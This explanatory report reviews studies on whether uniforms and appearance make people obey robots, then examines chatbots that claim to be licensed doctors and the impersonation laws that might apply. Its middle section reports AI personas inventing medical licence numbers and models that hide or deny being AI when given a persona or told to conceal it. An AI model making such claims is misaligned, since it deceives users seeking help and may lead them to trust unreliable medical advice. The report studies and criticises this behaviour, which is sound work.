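The virtual-reality paper's review contrasts the Toronto result with two others. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they perceived it as having more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put each participant in a team with a human and a robot, and found that whichever had authority influenced the participant more. By contrast, Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them, and might not accept that a robot has authority to punish.

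These findings can all be true, because the researchers gave robots authority in different ways and asked people to do different things, from accepting advice to accepting a punishment. Jois and Wagner's result matters most for police robots, because the power to punish is a large part of what a police uniform signals.

Chang and colleagues' online experiment, with 942 people in Taiwan, was much larger than any of these but found only a tiny effect. Participants watched a video of a Pepper robot guiding someone around a museum, then decided whether they would agree to four requests: filling in a questionnaire, walking the robot to its charger, donating 1,000 yen to robot research and listening to an advertisement. They agreed to 3.53 requests on average if the robot had the behaviours meant to create an authoritative presence, and to 3.42 if it did not. (The paper's counts for the separate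 requests give slightly higher averages, 3.66 and 3.54, with about the same gap.) Nearly everyone agreed to three of the four requests either way, which left little room for the behaviours to make a difference. Participants who agreed to donate also didn't have to pay anything.

People who had a stronger sense that an authority was present agreed to slightly more requests, roughly a tenth of a request for each extra point on the rating scale. When Chang's team asked whether the robot had the authority to make its requests, most people said the choice was theirs either way. Only a few said that it did because it represented the museum, but their answer is a very clear statement of the legitimacy explanation. They inferred this from the setting, since nothing in the robot's clothing indicated it.

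Authority also has to be recognisable. Chang and colleagues describe an android, built to look like a famous professor, that got people to shred documents and take a USB key from a hidden box, but only if they already knew of the professor's achievements and found the robot credible. A police uniform has an advantage here because almost everyone knows what the police do.

### What happens when someone dresses the robot

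The most direct test of a uniform, *Evaluating People’s Perception of Trust and Privacy based on Robot’s Appearance* (Rossi, Koay and Rossi, 2023), showed 54 participants videos of a Pepper robot. Each participant saw the robot dressed in one of three ways: in a striped vest and a police-like hat, in a black leather jacket, or in nothing. The videos were filmed from the viewpoint of a person entering a university building. The robot asked to see the visitor's identity documents, then told the visitor to stand still for a photograph.

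About 56% said they would show their documents and 57% said they would allow the photograph, and the outfit made no significant difference to either figure. The paper's probability of 0.06 for the documents, which would make the effect nearly significant, seems to be a misprint. The test statistic printed beside it (a chi-square of 0.814 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to a probability of about 0.67, so differences at least this large would arise by chance about two times in three.

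With about 18 people per outfit, the study would probably have detected an effect as large as the 46-point gap Bickman found between the guard and the civilian on the paper-bag request. But it could easily have missed a 20-point effect, which is still large enough to matter to a lawmaker.

The outfits also did not clearly separate the roles. Of all participants, 63% took the robot for security personnel. They chose that role more often when it wore the hat and vest, but many also chose it when the robot wore the leather jacket or no outfit, because a robot that asks for identity documents at a university reception desk is obviously doing security work. As in Chang's museum, people could already tell from the setting what the robot was for. A uniform may add little where the setting makes the role clear, but much more on an open street, where nothing else explains why a robot is giving orders.

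The other test is a course project from Bar-Ilan University in Israel. In *Does the clothing of a robot have an impact on people obedience*, Almog, Cohen and Levy asked 24 people to imagine a robot in various clothes at a checkpoint and a security check, and to rate how they would respond. Clothing raised the ratings for obedience and trust, and a blue uniform generally scored highest. The students acknowledge weaknesses including the small sample, biased participants and the difficulty of generalising to real settings. The most basic problem is that nobody had to obey the robot, and the ratings may be as poor a guide to behaviour as the predictions of Hofling's nurses.

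A robot's shape alone can make it look official. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of two robots giving the same instructions. The Turtlebot is a small box on wheels. The TIAGo has a humanoid upper body, and its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide. The table shows how many people said they would comply.

| Instruction | Turtlebot | TIAGo |
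|---|---|---|
| Follow the robot out during a fire alarm | 79% | 93% |
| Hand over a driving licence or other ID | 38% | 25% |
| Unplug another robot's internet cable | 88% | 66% |

The more imposing robot did better in the emergency and worse on the other two requests. Some people said they would comply with the Turtlebot because it seemed "nice" or "cute". The robots differed in many ways besides their build, so the figures are only weak evidence that an authoritative look helps when people want someone to take charge and may put them off when they suspect the robot wants something from them.

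In a separate online study, the same team asked 50 people which statement would best convince them to comply. For the fire alarm, the most common first choice was for the robot to repeat its instruction. For the ID request, only five people chose that, while 15 preferred an explanation of how the robot had selected them. People seem more willing to accept a robot's instruction without an explanation in an emergency than at an identity check.

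Two other experiments gave robots signs of a role and measured what people did. In one, cited by Rossi and colleagues, people were more likely to help a robot into a locked university dormitory when it was disguised as a food delivery agent. This is probably the best evidence that a false sign of a role can get people to help a robot, and in this case the help breached security. The disguise gave people a reason to open the door, but a food delivery agent, like Bickman's milkman, has no right to give orders.

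The other experiment used a written label. Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* describes how 42 volunteers followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. Weerawardhana and colleagues report that participants who had seen the robot go wrong still followed its directions in a simulated emergency, even though they could have used a real fire exit. The label may have contributed to their compliance, but every volunteer saw it, so the experiment cannot show how much.

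Newer research has not filled the gap. In *Designing Robot Identity*, Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024) designed clothes for robots in two roles, medical professional and hotel receptionist. They tested far more people than Rossi's team did, with 93 in the clothing study and 273 in a later video study, but they studied whether the clothes changed the robot's perceived gender and did not measure compliance. In *Material Driven HRI Design*, Friedman, Weatherwax and Zhu (2026) say that research on dressing robots remains limited. They found that only 14 of the 271 robots in an online guide wore clothes, which may help explain why so few people have studied the question.

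### The missing experiment

One experiment would settle most of this. A robot would stand in a public place and give the same recorded instruction to everyone it addressed. Each day it would be randomly assigned a police-style uniform, a delivery company's colours or no uniform. The delivery colours, like the milkman's clothes in Bickman's experiment, would help separate the effect of looking official from the effect of wearing any uniform. The robot would address, say, every tenth passer-by, so that nobody could pick the people who looked most obliging.

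A study of whether a uniform makes people more likely to obey a robot would need many more people than the existing studies had. If half of pedestrians obey the robot when it has no uniform, a study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise to 60%, it would need about 390 in each group. Testing whether a uniform has less effect for a robot than for a person takes even more people, because it means comparing two differences. If the effect were 20 percentage points smaller for the robot, the study would need nearly 200 people in each of four groups, or about 800 altogether.

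The choice of instruction matters as much as the numbers. "Please step back behind the line" is within a traffic officer's job, while a request to fill in a survey is not. Including both would show whether a robot's uniform also gets people to comply with requests outside that job, as a badge did when it got pedestrians to hand over a dime. *A Matter of Height* (2025), an experiment on whether taller robots get more compliance, has a good measure for the survey request. Its robot brought a 300-question questionnaire into the room just after participants were told the experiment was over, and the researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. A count can pick up smaller differences than a yes or a no.

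Police forces that already use robots are well placed to test this. Hangzhou's traffic police could take the caps and vests off some of their robots on randomly chosen days and compare how many riders stop behind the line when the robots wear them and when they don't. Nobody would have to impersonate the police, because the robots do work for them. Manufacturers' figures from the streets cannot answer the question without such a comparison.

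A useful further test would include a uniform that belongs to no organisation, like the one in Bushman's 1988 study. If riders obeyed it as readily as the real cap, they would be responding to the general look of a uniform, whether or not it belonged to a police force.

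## Why do chatbots claim to be doctors or lawyers, and do users believe them?

A chatbot that claims to have a medical licence is usually playing a role someone wrote for it, and it gives a licence number because a doctor in that conversation would have one. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Models that readily acknowledge being AI in ordinary use often stop doing so when they are given a professional role. Researchers know much less about whether users believe these claims, and even less about whether they act on them.

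### How a false licence number arises

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word based on everything written so far. The deployer usually places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, and any persona is assigned there. In one experiment, *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) used a system prompt that described the model as "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience".

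Developers train models to follow such instructions. Companies that sell AI companions and role-play also have a commercial reason to keep the chatbot in character, since many of their users come for the immersion.

When a user asks a chatbot playing a doctor whether it is licensed, the chatbot tends to say yes, because that is how a doctor would answer in the human writing that models learn from. If the user asks for the licence number, the model has none to look up, so it makes up a string that looks right. Kindroid, a companion-chatbot company, gave much the same explanation to the news organisation Spotlight PA, as White reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026). It said its model "produces plausible-sounding output that matches the role", just as it would invent a case citation or a patient's history, and cannot query the medical board's registry.

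The invented details then become part of the conversation, and later answers can build on them. One of Diep's neurosurgeon personas described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations, though the prompt had mentioned only the 25 years and some top medical centres.

None of these steps is specific to medicine. A lawyer persona could produce a bar number in the same way, though the tests described below used doctors and other occupations, not lawyers.

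### Five services that gave false numbers

In June 2026 Spotlight PA repeated the approach that Pennsylvania's investigators had used on Character.AI, testing ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots it found through online articles and message boards. On each, a reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, typed a description to generate a doctor. The reporter then listed hypothetical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

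When a Spotlight PA reporter prompted them, characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) had warned in January that general-purpose chatbots, too, may "falsely assert professional qualifications". Spotlight PA's result suggests that the best-known ones now do so less readily than role-play services, but it was a reporter's check, not a systematic audit. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a service that made no false claim in this check might make one on another day.

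On Talkie, the reporter found "Dr. Jenna", a ready-made character with more than 37,000 "connectors". It said it had practised medicine for five years and gave its licence number as 12345. A careful reader would doubt that number, but Emilie's PS306189 looks much more convincing, and only someone who checks the register would know it is invalid.

Replika has no ready-made doctor characters because users must create their own. The reporter's character at first said that it could not give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. The reporter then told it that it was a doctor, and that single instruction was enough to make it supply a false licence number.

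Who gives that instruction also matters. On Replika, the user had created the doctor and had every reason to know it was fictional, whereas a visitor who comes across Dr. Jenna had no part in writing the character.

Replika replied that it "is not a medical triage service" and had never offered itself as one, but said it had "taken measures" to address valid concerns in the state's lawsuit. Kindroid pointed to its terms of service, under which its products are for entertainment and do not offer medical advice. The other three companies did not answer questions about their safeguards.

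People may use a product for something other than its stated purpose. Replika said in its reply that users come "to talk through what's going on in their lives", which is also a reason people see therapists.

### Does a chatbot with a profession acknowledge being an AI?

Diep, a researcher at Google, tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with six system prompts. Four prompts described a professional with a human career, one described an AI assistant, and one was empty. Diep then asked each model four questions in a fixed order: how it had acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what its limitations were, and how it knew that its explanations about itself were accurate. Fifty conversations for each combination of model and prompt produced 19,200 answers.

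Another language model judged whether the chatbot acknowledged being an AI in each answer. The test was lenient, since a mention of training data counted even if the chatbot went on speaking as a surgeon.

| Persona | Acknowledged being an AI, first question | All four questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| No persona | 100% | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
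| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The neurosurgeon has the lowest acknowledgement rate overall, but the restaurant owner and the musician, who need no licence, had even lower rates on the first question. Having any human life story seems to suppress the acknowledgement, and the medical title may add little. The financial advisor is the exception, and the reason isn't clear, because Diep tested only one wording for each profession and the wordings differed in how much biography they supplied.

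The rates rose as the conversations went on, but that may be because of the questions. The last question comes close to asking the model how it works, which people who consult a chatbot about symptoms are unlikely to do.

Averaged over the four professional personas, the models acknowledged being an AI in 2.8% to 74.2% of answers, and their size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, while DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size, acknowledged it in only 17.6% of answers. Developers' training choices probably account for much of a gap like that, and if so, developers can also close it.

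A further experiment changed one phrase at a time in the neurosurgeon's prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" in place of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

So the models could tell the truth without giving up the role, and many did when the instruction dealt with that exact situation. A general appeal to honesty barely helped, perhaps because a model playing a surgeon answers as an honest surgeon would. Even the specific instruction raised the rate by more than ten percentage points in only 12 of the 16 models.

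These percentages don't measure how often chatbots claim false credentials. A chatbot may fail to disclose that it is an AI without claiming to have a medical degree, and Diep never asked for a licence number.

### Asking "Are you an AI?"

Diep's questions left it to the model to mention that it was an AI. Two studies from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked directly. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 20 phrasings of the question and 35 system prompts, repeating each combination ten times, for 7,000 text exchanges per model. As plain assistants, most of the models almost always said that they were AI. Telling them to be a 20-year-old called Jane cut the rate to under 50% in most cases. Jane has no profession, which again suggests that adopting a persona reduces disclosure whether or not the persona has a professional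 title.

When explicitly instructed not to say it was an AI, every model disclosed this less than 1.5% of the time. The rate stayed below 25% even when a contrary instruction, "Always disclose you are AI when asked", was added at the start.

*RealityTest* (2026) put questions that people had written themselves to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion. Disclosure ranged from 8% to 92%. OpenAI's GPT-4o was at 13% and its GPT-5.1 at 86%, while Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 52% to 92%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, so two people using the same chatbot may get different answers.

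Neither study covered credentials, and the distinction that Gausen and colleagues draw doesn't clearly account for them. They treat being an AI as a fact that a system should always disclose when someone asks, and a role as something it can perform. By their account, a chatbot may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" without deceiving anyone, because it can tutor maths. But the true answer to "Are you a licensed doctor?" depends on whether a board has issued a licence, however well the chatbot performs the role. A developer who adopted their rule would also need to require the chatbot to disclose, when asked, whether it holds a licence.

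Chatbots that stop claiming false credentials may still not make clear that they are AI. TWiT, a technology podcast network, describes how Meta's "therapist" chatbots began replying that they were not licensed but could offer a space to talk, yet still did not clearly say that they were AI. The change looked like a keyword filter, which users can get around by choosing other words.

### What developers' own rules require

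On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it around five values, as the company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the honesty value requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The care value includes following relevant professional norms. A chatbot that gives an invented licence number to someone seeking medical help seems to violate both values.

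However, the document is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which could make the same licence number acceptable. A novelist who asks for a scene in a clinic may want the doctor to have a licence number, and refusing to supply one would be pedantic. But someone who asks the same character about chest pain and then asks whether it is really licensed wants a true answer. The model has to distinguish between these users, often from a few lines of text.

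The order in which instructions take priority may matter as much as the values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds this order essentially unchanged. Root-level rules, which come only from the Spec, rank highest, while users can explicitly override user-level principles. The tests with suppression instructions show why this order matters. A rule about credentials that a deployer or user could switch off would not help much on a role-play service, where the persona itself is an instruction to be a doctor.

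Mowshowitz also notes that the root-level rules in the new text put more emphasis on violations of applicable law. If courts hold that a chatbot breaks the law by claiming to have a licence, OpenAI would have a reason within its own framework to forbid the claim, whatever the persona.

According to Mowshowitz's comparison, Anthropic's equivalent document, the Claude constitution, emphasizes character and virtue more than rules of action. Diep's result gives some reason to worry about relying on any broad value, since "Always prioritize honesty" changed the neurosurgeon result by less than four points. But Diep added that sentence to a prompt, whereas developers use these documents in training, which can change behaviour much more deeply. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

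The rules that role-play companies publish are mostly terms of service, which govern the user's conduct more than the model's. White reports that several make users responsible for verifying what the AI tells them. To verify a licence number, a user would have to search a state register, which few people do even with human doctors.

### Do people trust the title?

Diep's review of earlier research covers two user studies. Metzger and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a conversational agent more when it used an authoritative style. Reani and colleagues (2026) studied a system that supports financial decisions and found that people who saw it as more human-like also trusted it more. Those who trusted it more because it seemed competent also perceived less risk.

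Both findings make it plausible that a doctor's title would raise trust, but neither isolates the title's effect. A chatbot can adopt an authoritative style without a title. The financial study reports an association, so people who already trusted the system may have come to see it as more human.

Trusting advice is also different from following it. In Chang and colleagues' video study, compliance rose slightly while ratings of the robot's authority fell. The experiment Chang and colleagues cite on expert phrasing measured whether people followed a robot's suggestions, but it leaves open whether adding "Dr" to a chatbot's name has any further effect once the chatbot already talks like a doctor.

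The competing explanations from research on uniforms lead to different predictions about titles. If people defer to a title because they assume expertise, it should matter most to users who cannot judge the advice. If they respond to legitimacy, adding a licence number should increase deference, because it implies that a board has examined the speaker. A fair test would give people identical advice from the same chatbot under a plain name, a doctor's title, or a title with a licence number, and record whether they followed it.

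The harm from misplaced trust would depend on how good the advice is. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, co-authored a study in which physicians judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76% of the time. She told Spotlight PA that the models' error rate was more than double an average physician's. A false licence number could discourage a user from getting a second opinion.

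Pennsylvania can pursue its case without settling these questions. Its Department of State notes in the complaint that the Medical Practice Act lets the state seek an injunction without showing that anyone was injured.

### The reply that users know it is a role-play

Role-play companies answer that their users are not fooled, and for many users this must be right. Someone who types "you are a doctor" into Replika knows that the chatbot is playing a role they gave it. Many services also label their characters as fictional, although Kraschnewski doubts that users take in the disclaimers. The chatbots gave the documented false numbers to a state investigator and a reporter, both of whom were testing them. These cases show that chatbots make the claim, but not that any patient has believed it.

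*RealityTest* offers a little evidence on how often people lose track of whether they are talking to an AI. It surveyed 503 people in the UK and reviewed 50 Reddit threads, collecting 356 reports of uncertainty about whether the other party was human. Only seven concerned AI companions or therapy, while 277 concerned customer service. Far more people deal with customer service than with AI therapists, so the counts don't show how often companion users become confused. The paper says these users know at first that they are talking to an AI, but that their awareness "may fade".

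A user who knows that Dr. Jenna is an AI could still suppose that a medical board had approved it or that a licensed doctor supervised its answers, and a licence number encourages that mistake.

Diep's experiment shows another weakness in the reply. The models acknowledged being AI about half as often when the prompt described the neurosurgeon as a role-play, even though that label is supposed to make the fiction safe for the user.

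Gausen and colleagues propose a compromise in which a chatbot stays in character until the user directly asks whether it is an AI. The same approach would work for licences. A user enjoying the fiction loses very little if a pretend doctor admits it has no licence when asked whether its licence is real. But this protects only users who ask. When *RealityTest* put people in ambiguous conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% asked outright.

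## Do laws against impersonating officials apply to machines?

Laws against impersonating officials apply to the people and companies behind a machine but not to the machine itself. They work against a scammer who uses an AI voice to pose as a tax official, because the scammer knows the claim is false and uses it to get money. But they are often too narrow to cover a company whose robot looks like a police vehicle, because most of the offences require a person to pretend to be an official, and the company can argue that it never did so.

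An imaginary robot helps show how the laws differ. A private security firm uses it to patrol a shopping centre's car park. The robot is black and white like the city's patrol cars, has a copy of the city police badge on its side, and broadcasts orders to leave over a loudspeaker. The police have nothing to do with it, so both the paint and the badge are false markers.

### What the offences require

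The American offences in the table come from the U.S. Code, under the headings *Officer or employee of the United States* (2020) and *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The others, which apply in England and Wales, come from section 90 of the Police Act 1996, headed *Impersonation, etc* (2012). The American offences begin with "whoever", so anyone can commit them. The section 90 offences begin with "any person", though the second and third exclude police officers.

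| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 912 | Pretending to be a federal officer or employee, and either acting as one or demanding or obtaining something of value | Knowing that the claim is false | 3 years |
| 18 U.S.C. § 701 | Making, selling or possessing a federal badge or identity card, or an imitation, without authorisation | None stated | 6 months |
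| 18 U.S.C. § 702 | Wearing a uniform of the armed forces or Public Health Service, or something like a distinctive part of one, without authority | None stated | 6 months |
| Police Act, s. 90(1) | Impersonating a police officer, or falsely suggesting that one is an officer | Intent to deceive | 6 months |
| Police Act, s. 90(2) | Wearing police uniform in a way "calculated to deceive" | None stated separately | None (fine only) |
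| Police Act, s. 90(3) | Possessing an article of police uniform | None stated, but the accused must prove a lawful source and purpose | None (fine only) |

All of these laws target false markers. If the city police had put their own badge on the robot, as the Hangzhou police did with their caps, none of these laws would have prohibited it.

The knowledge requirement in § 912 comes from court decisions such as *United States v. Jeremy Wade* (2020). Wearing a badge and a holstered gun, Wade went to the house of a woman he had known in high school and claimed to be investigating a suspect. He later left her a business card that described him as a Drug Enforcement Administration special agent, with a note hinting that she should go out with him.

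Judge Manion, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction and held that Wade's motive was irrelevant. Wade was guilty because he knew he was not an agent and, while posing as one, did something to make the woman act as she otherwise would not have, such as opening her door to an armed man. The requirement that an impersonator do something of this kind separates the crime from boasting and helps § 912 survive free-speech challenges.

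Courts have disagreed about whether prosecutors must also prove an intent to defraud. Congress removed those words from § 912 in 1948. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Element Issue -- 18 USC 912 -- Intent To Defraud*, an archived guide for prosecutors, one appeals court still required that intent in 1972, while several others have not. The Ninth Circuit's *False Impersonation of Federal Officer or Employee* (2017), a model jury instruction for the western states, leaves it out.

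Sections 701 and 702 don't mention a state of mind, while § 703, which covers the uniforms of friendly foreign countries, requires an "intent to deceive or mislead". Under the first two, a company might be convicted even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone, but a prosecutor might still have to prove knowledge. As Manion noted, the Supreme Court has told judges to generally read a guilty-mind requirement into criminal statutes that omit one.

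### Who is pretending when a robot looks official?

US federal law defines "whoever" to include companies as well as individuals, and English law does the same for "person". Neither definition includes a robot or a chatbot. A prosecutor therefore has to find a human or a company that did what the statute forbids, with the required state of mind.

Section 912 does not cover the car-park robot, because city police officers are not federal officers. Suppose the firm repaints the robot in the colours of a federal police agency. The firm now knows that the marker is false, and the order to leave makes people do something they might not otherwise do. The order counts even though any property owner may tell people to leave, because the court in Wade's case held that the act need not be one that only a real officer could perform. But it is still unclear whether anyone has pretended to be "an officer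 or employee". The firm's managers have not claimed to be either, and the robot is a box on wheels that does not look like an employee.

In the closest precedent, a defendant trying to reassure a client wrote herself a letter on a congressman's letterhead, signed it with the name of an aide who did not exist, and forwarded it (Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel*, 2014). A jury convicted her under § 912, and the appeals court agreed that she had pretended to be a federal employee. One judge dissented, arguing that she had not (Ninth Circuit, *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel*, 2014).

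A chatbot persona is much like that invented aide. If a company tells its chatbot to introduce itself as an FBI agent and collect information from callers, the majority's reasoning would probably make the company guilty, because it too has invented an official and supplied the words. The robot in federal colours is a weaker case because nobody has invented an officer, though the case becomes stronger if the robot's loudspeaker announces an officer's name.

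Another federal provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), would make it harder for the company to blame the machine. It applies to anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves, so it is no defence that software spoke the false words if the person meant it to.

A company that did not instruct its chatbot to make a false claim may have a good defence. Emilie's licence number probably arose without such an instruction. Suppose a tax-preparation company's chatbot told a customer, without being instructed to, that it worked for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Nobody at the company would have known about the claim, so nobody would have had the knowledge that § 912 requires. The company's position would get worse if customers complained and it left the chatbot running, but a prosecutor would still have to argue that failing to stop a false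 claim amounts to making one.

Section 701 is about the badge itself, so it does not matter who is pretending. A firm that puts an imitation federal badge on its robot has made or at least possessed the badge, whatever anyone believes about the robot. The section does not protect city badges, however, and neither does Section 702, which covers people who wear military or Public Health Service uniforms.

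State laws cover impersonation of local police, but some have the same gap as § 912. California's Penal Code § 538d punishes people who wilfully wear, exhibit or use a peace officer's insignia to make others believe fraudulently that they are peace officers. The security firm exhibits the insignia, but the false belief it creates is about the robot, or perhaps about who sent it, and not that one of the firm's managers is an officer.

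The first English offence is similar. It covers an act that falsely suggests that the person doing it is a police officer ("that he is such a member"). Prosecutors would not have to prove much about intent for the second offence, because in *Turner v Shearer* (1972) an English court read "calculated to deceive" in an earlier Police Act as "likely to deceive". But the second offence requires someone to wear the uniform, and the firm does not wear one.

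The possession offence fits the robot best. It covers the kind of badge that police forces issue to officers and anything that looks like one, so a firm with a copied badge on its robot would have to prove that it got the badge lawfully and had it for a lawful purpose. The offence probably does not cover the paint, since police forces do not issue paintwork to officers. The maximum fine is only £200, which a security firm could treat as a running cost.

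### A scammer with an AI voice

The same laws work much better against a scammer. Suppose someone uses voice-generating software to call a retired woman, says the call is from the IRS and demands immediate payment. The scammer is a person who knows the claim is false and uses it to demand money, and the synthetic voice is legally a tool, like Wade's business card. Section 912 covers this conduct, and even a court that required intent to defraud would find it here.

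The scammer does not have to ask for money. In mid-2025, according to a State Department cable, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. A person who does that to get information is trying to influence what officials do, which could be enough to convict them under the same part of § 912 as Wade.

If the scammer poses as a county sheriff, § 912 does not apply, but state impersonation laws and the federal wire fraud law may. The wire fraud law would also matter if the scammer told an AI agent to collect money from a list of people and the agent posed as a tax official without being told to. A prosecutor might struggle to prove that the scammer knew about the false title, but would find it much easier to prove a scheme to cheat people.

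Scammers are usually harder to find than a law that applies to them. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams of all kinds, with or without AI, in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). In the fiscal year that began in October 2025, federal prosecutors had by June 2026 brought only 21 cases under § 912 (TRAC, *Officer or employee of the United States*) and three under § 701 (TRAC, *Official badges, identification cards, other insignia*). Prosecutors can charge an imposter with fraud instead, so these counts do not show how many imposters they pursued.

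Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in the US House in November 2025, and the House sent it to committee. As introduced, it would make using AI to impersonate a federal official punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Section 912 already allows three years, so the main change would be the larger fine. That seems unlikely to deter many scammers who already expect not to be caught. The penalty also would not apply to a robot dressed as the city police, because it covers only impersonation of federal officials.

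### The FTC's rule on companies

An FTC civil rule is easier to apply to the security firm, because the agency usually targets businesses and does not have to prove intent. Since April 2024, *Impersonation of government prohibited* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, has made it unlawful to "materially and falsely pose as" a government body or officer in commerce, or to misrepresent an affiliation with one. The rule covers federal, state and local governments, and a parallel provision protects businesses.

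The ban on false affiliation removes the firm's best defence, because the FTC would only have to show that the badge and paint falsely implied that the city police had endorsed the patrol. It would not have to show that the firm or the robot had posed as an officer. The FTC gave the use of a government seal on a vehicle as an example of what it meant to prohibit when it explained the rule in the Federal Register (2024).

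However, the falsehood must be material, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* defines as likely to affect someone's "choice of, or conduct regarding, goods or services". If the robot orders a shopper out of the car park before she reaches the shops, the false badge has arguably affected her conduct as a customer. If it makes a homeless man sleeping there leave, the connection with goods or services is much weaker. The rule may therefore give the least protection to the people a security robot is most likely to confront.

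The FTC added the materiality and commerce requirements partly to exclude costumes, parody and political speech, after critics complained that the draft could make it illegal to dress as a politician for a Halloween party. It refused to require criminal intent. To win civil penalties, though, it must show that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and broke the rule, or that the circumstances made this clear.

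The FTC wanted the rule largely because it lets the agency recover money for victims faster, after a Supreme Court decision had removed another way to do so. Newsroom America reports that by October 2026 the agency had won more than $80 million for consumers under the rule and taken down 19 websites that impersonated the FTC. The $80 million equals only about 2% of what Americans reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone.

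The rule hardly addresses suppliers, such as a manufacturer that sells the robot with a police badge already attached but doesn't send it on patrol, or a company that makes voice software but doesn't place the calls. In 2022 the FTC proposed making it unlawful to provide the "means and instrumentalities" of impersonation. Some supporters argued that this would help with foreign scammers, who are beyond the reach of US courts but buy services from American companies. Others warned that suppliers could be liable without knowing what their customers were doing.

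The FTC left that provision out of the final rule. The same day, in a separate Federal Register (2024) notice, it proposed a narrower version for suppliers who know, or have reason to know, that someone will use their goods or services for unlawful impersonation. It also proposed a ban on impersonating individuals. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in a press release that voice cloning and other AI-driven scams made protection "more critical than ever". Legal Dive told companies they could face enforcement if criminals used their AI tools.

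Representatives of technology companies, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade group TechNet, objected to the supplier provision. Several argued that it might force companies to police how customers used their products and discourage them from developing useful ones, according to a further Federal Register (2024) notice. In that notice, published in December 2024, the FTC decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time", though it went ahead with a hearing on impersonating individuals.

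The objection is much stronger for voice software than for the robot. Most people who buy a voice generator have lawful uses for it, and its maker may have no way to tell which customer will pretend to be a tax official. But a manufacturer that sells a private firm a robot with a copied police badge knows the badge will suggest police authority. A rule limited to suppliers of ready-made false markers would avoid most of the burden that the technology companies described.

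Suppliers may still be liable even though the provision was dropped. The FTC had argued that its governing statute already forbids supplying the means of deception, and that the proposal therefore would not have changed what was legal. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this. The agency has made such claims against suppliers before, "albeit rarely", and could presumably make one against the robot's manufacturer, but it would lack the quicker route to compensation that a rule provides.

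In September 2026 the FTC began considering another change, this time aimed at online platforms. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties" whether or not those parties are legitimate. PolicyRisk's *Lone Petitioner Urges FTC to Expose AI's Sneaky Customer Profiling* gives 30 November as the deadline for comments, and Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) notes that the agency has not proposed specific wording. A rule on advertisements might stop some scammers from finding victims, but it would not affect the robot or a scammer who telephones people.

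### What private guards may wear and drive

State rules for private guards are the closest precedent for a rule on robots. Guards do some of the same work as the police and can easily be mistaken for them, a problem states have dealt with for decades. Several of these rules directly control how guards or their vehicles look, so officials do not always have to prove that someone set out to impersonate an officer.

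California requires uniformed guards who work for private patrol companies to wear a patch on each shoulder with the words "private security" and the company's name (Business and Professions Code § 7582.26). This resembles a rule requiring AI systems to disclose that they are machines, except that the guards disclose that they are private. That disclosure would be more useful for the car-park robot, because anyone can see that it is a robot, but nobody can tell from its paint that the police did not send it.

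Section 1702.130 of the Texas Occupations Code forbids licensed security companies and their staff to use insignia or uniforms with intent to suggest a connection with the government. It also forbids them to use a title, insignia or uniform that includes the word "police", whether or not they intend to suggest such a connection. A company can "use" an insignia by putting it on a robot, and the rule concerns false impressions about the company's own connections, so a court can apply it without deciding whether a robot can pretend to be an officer.

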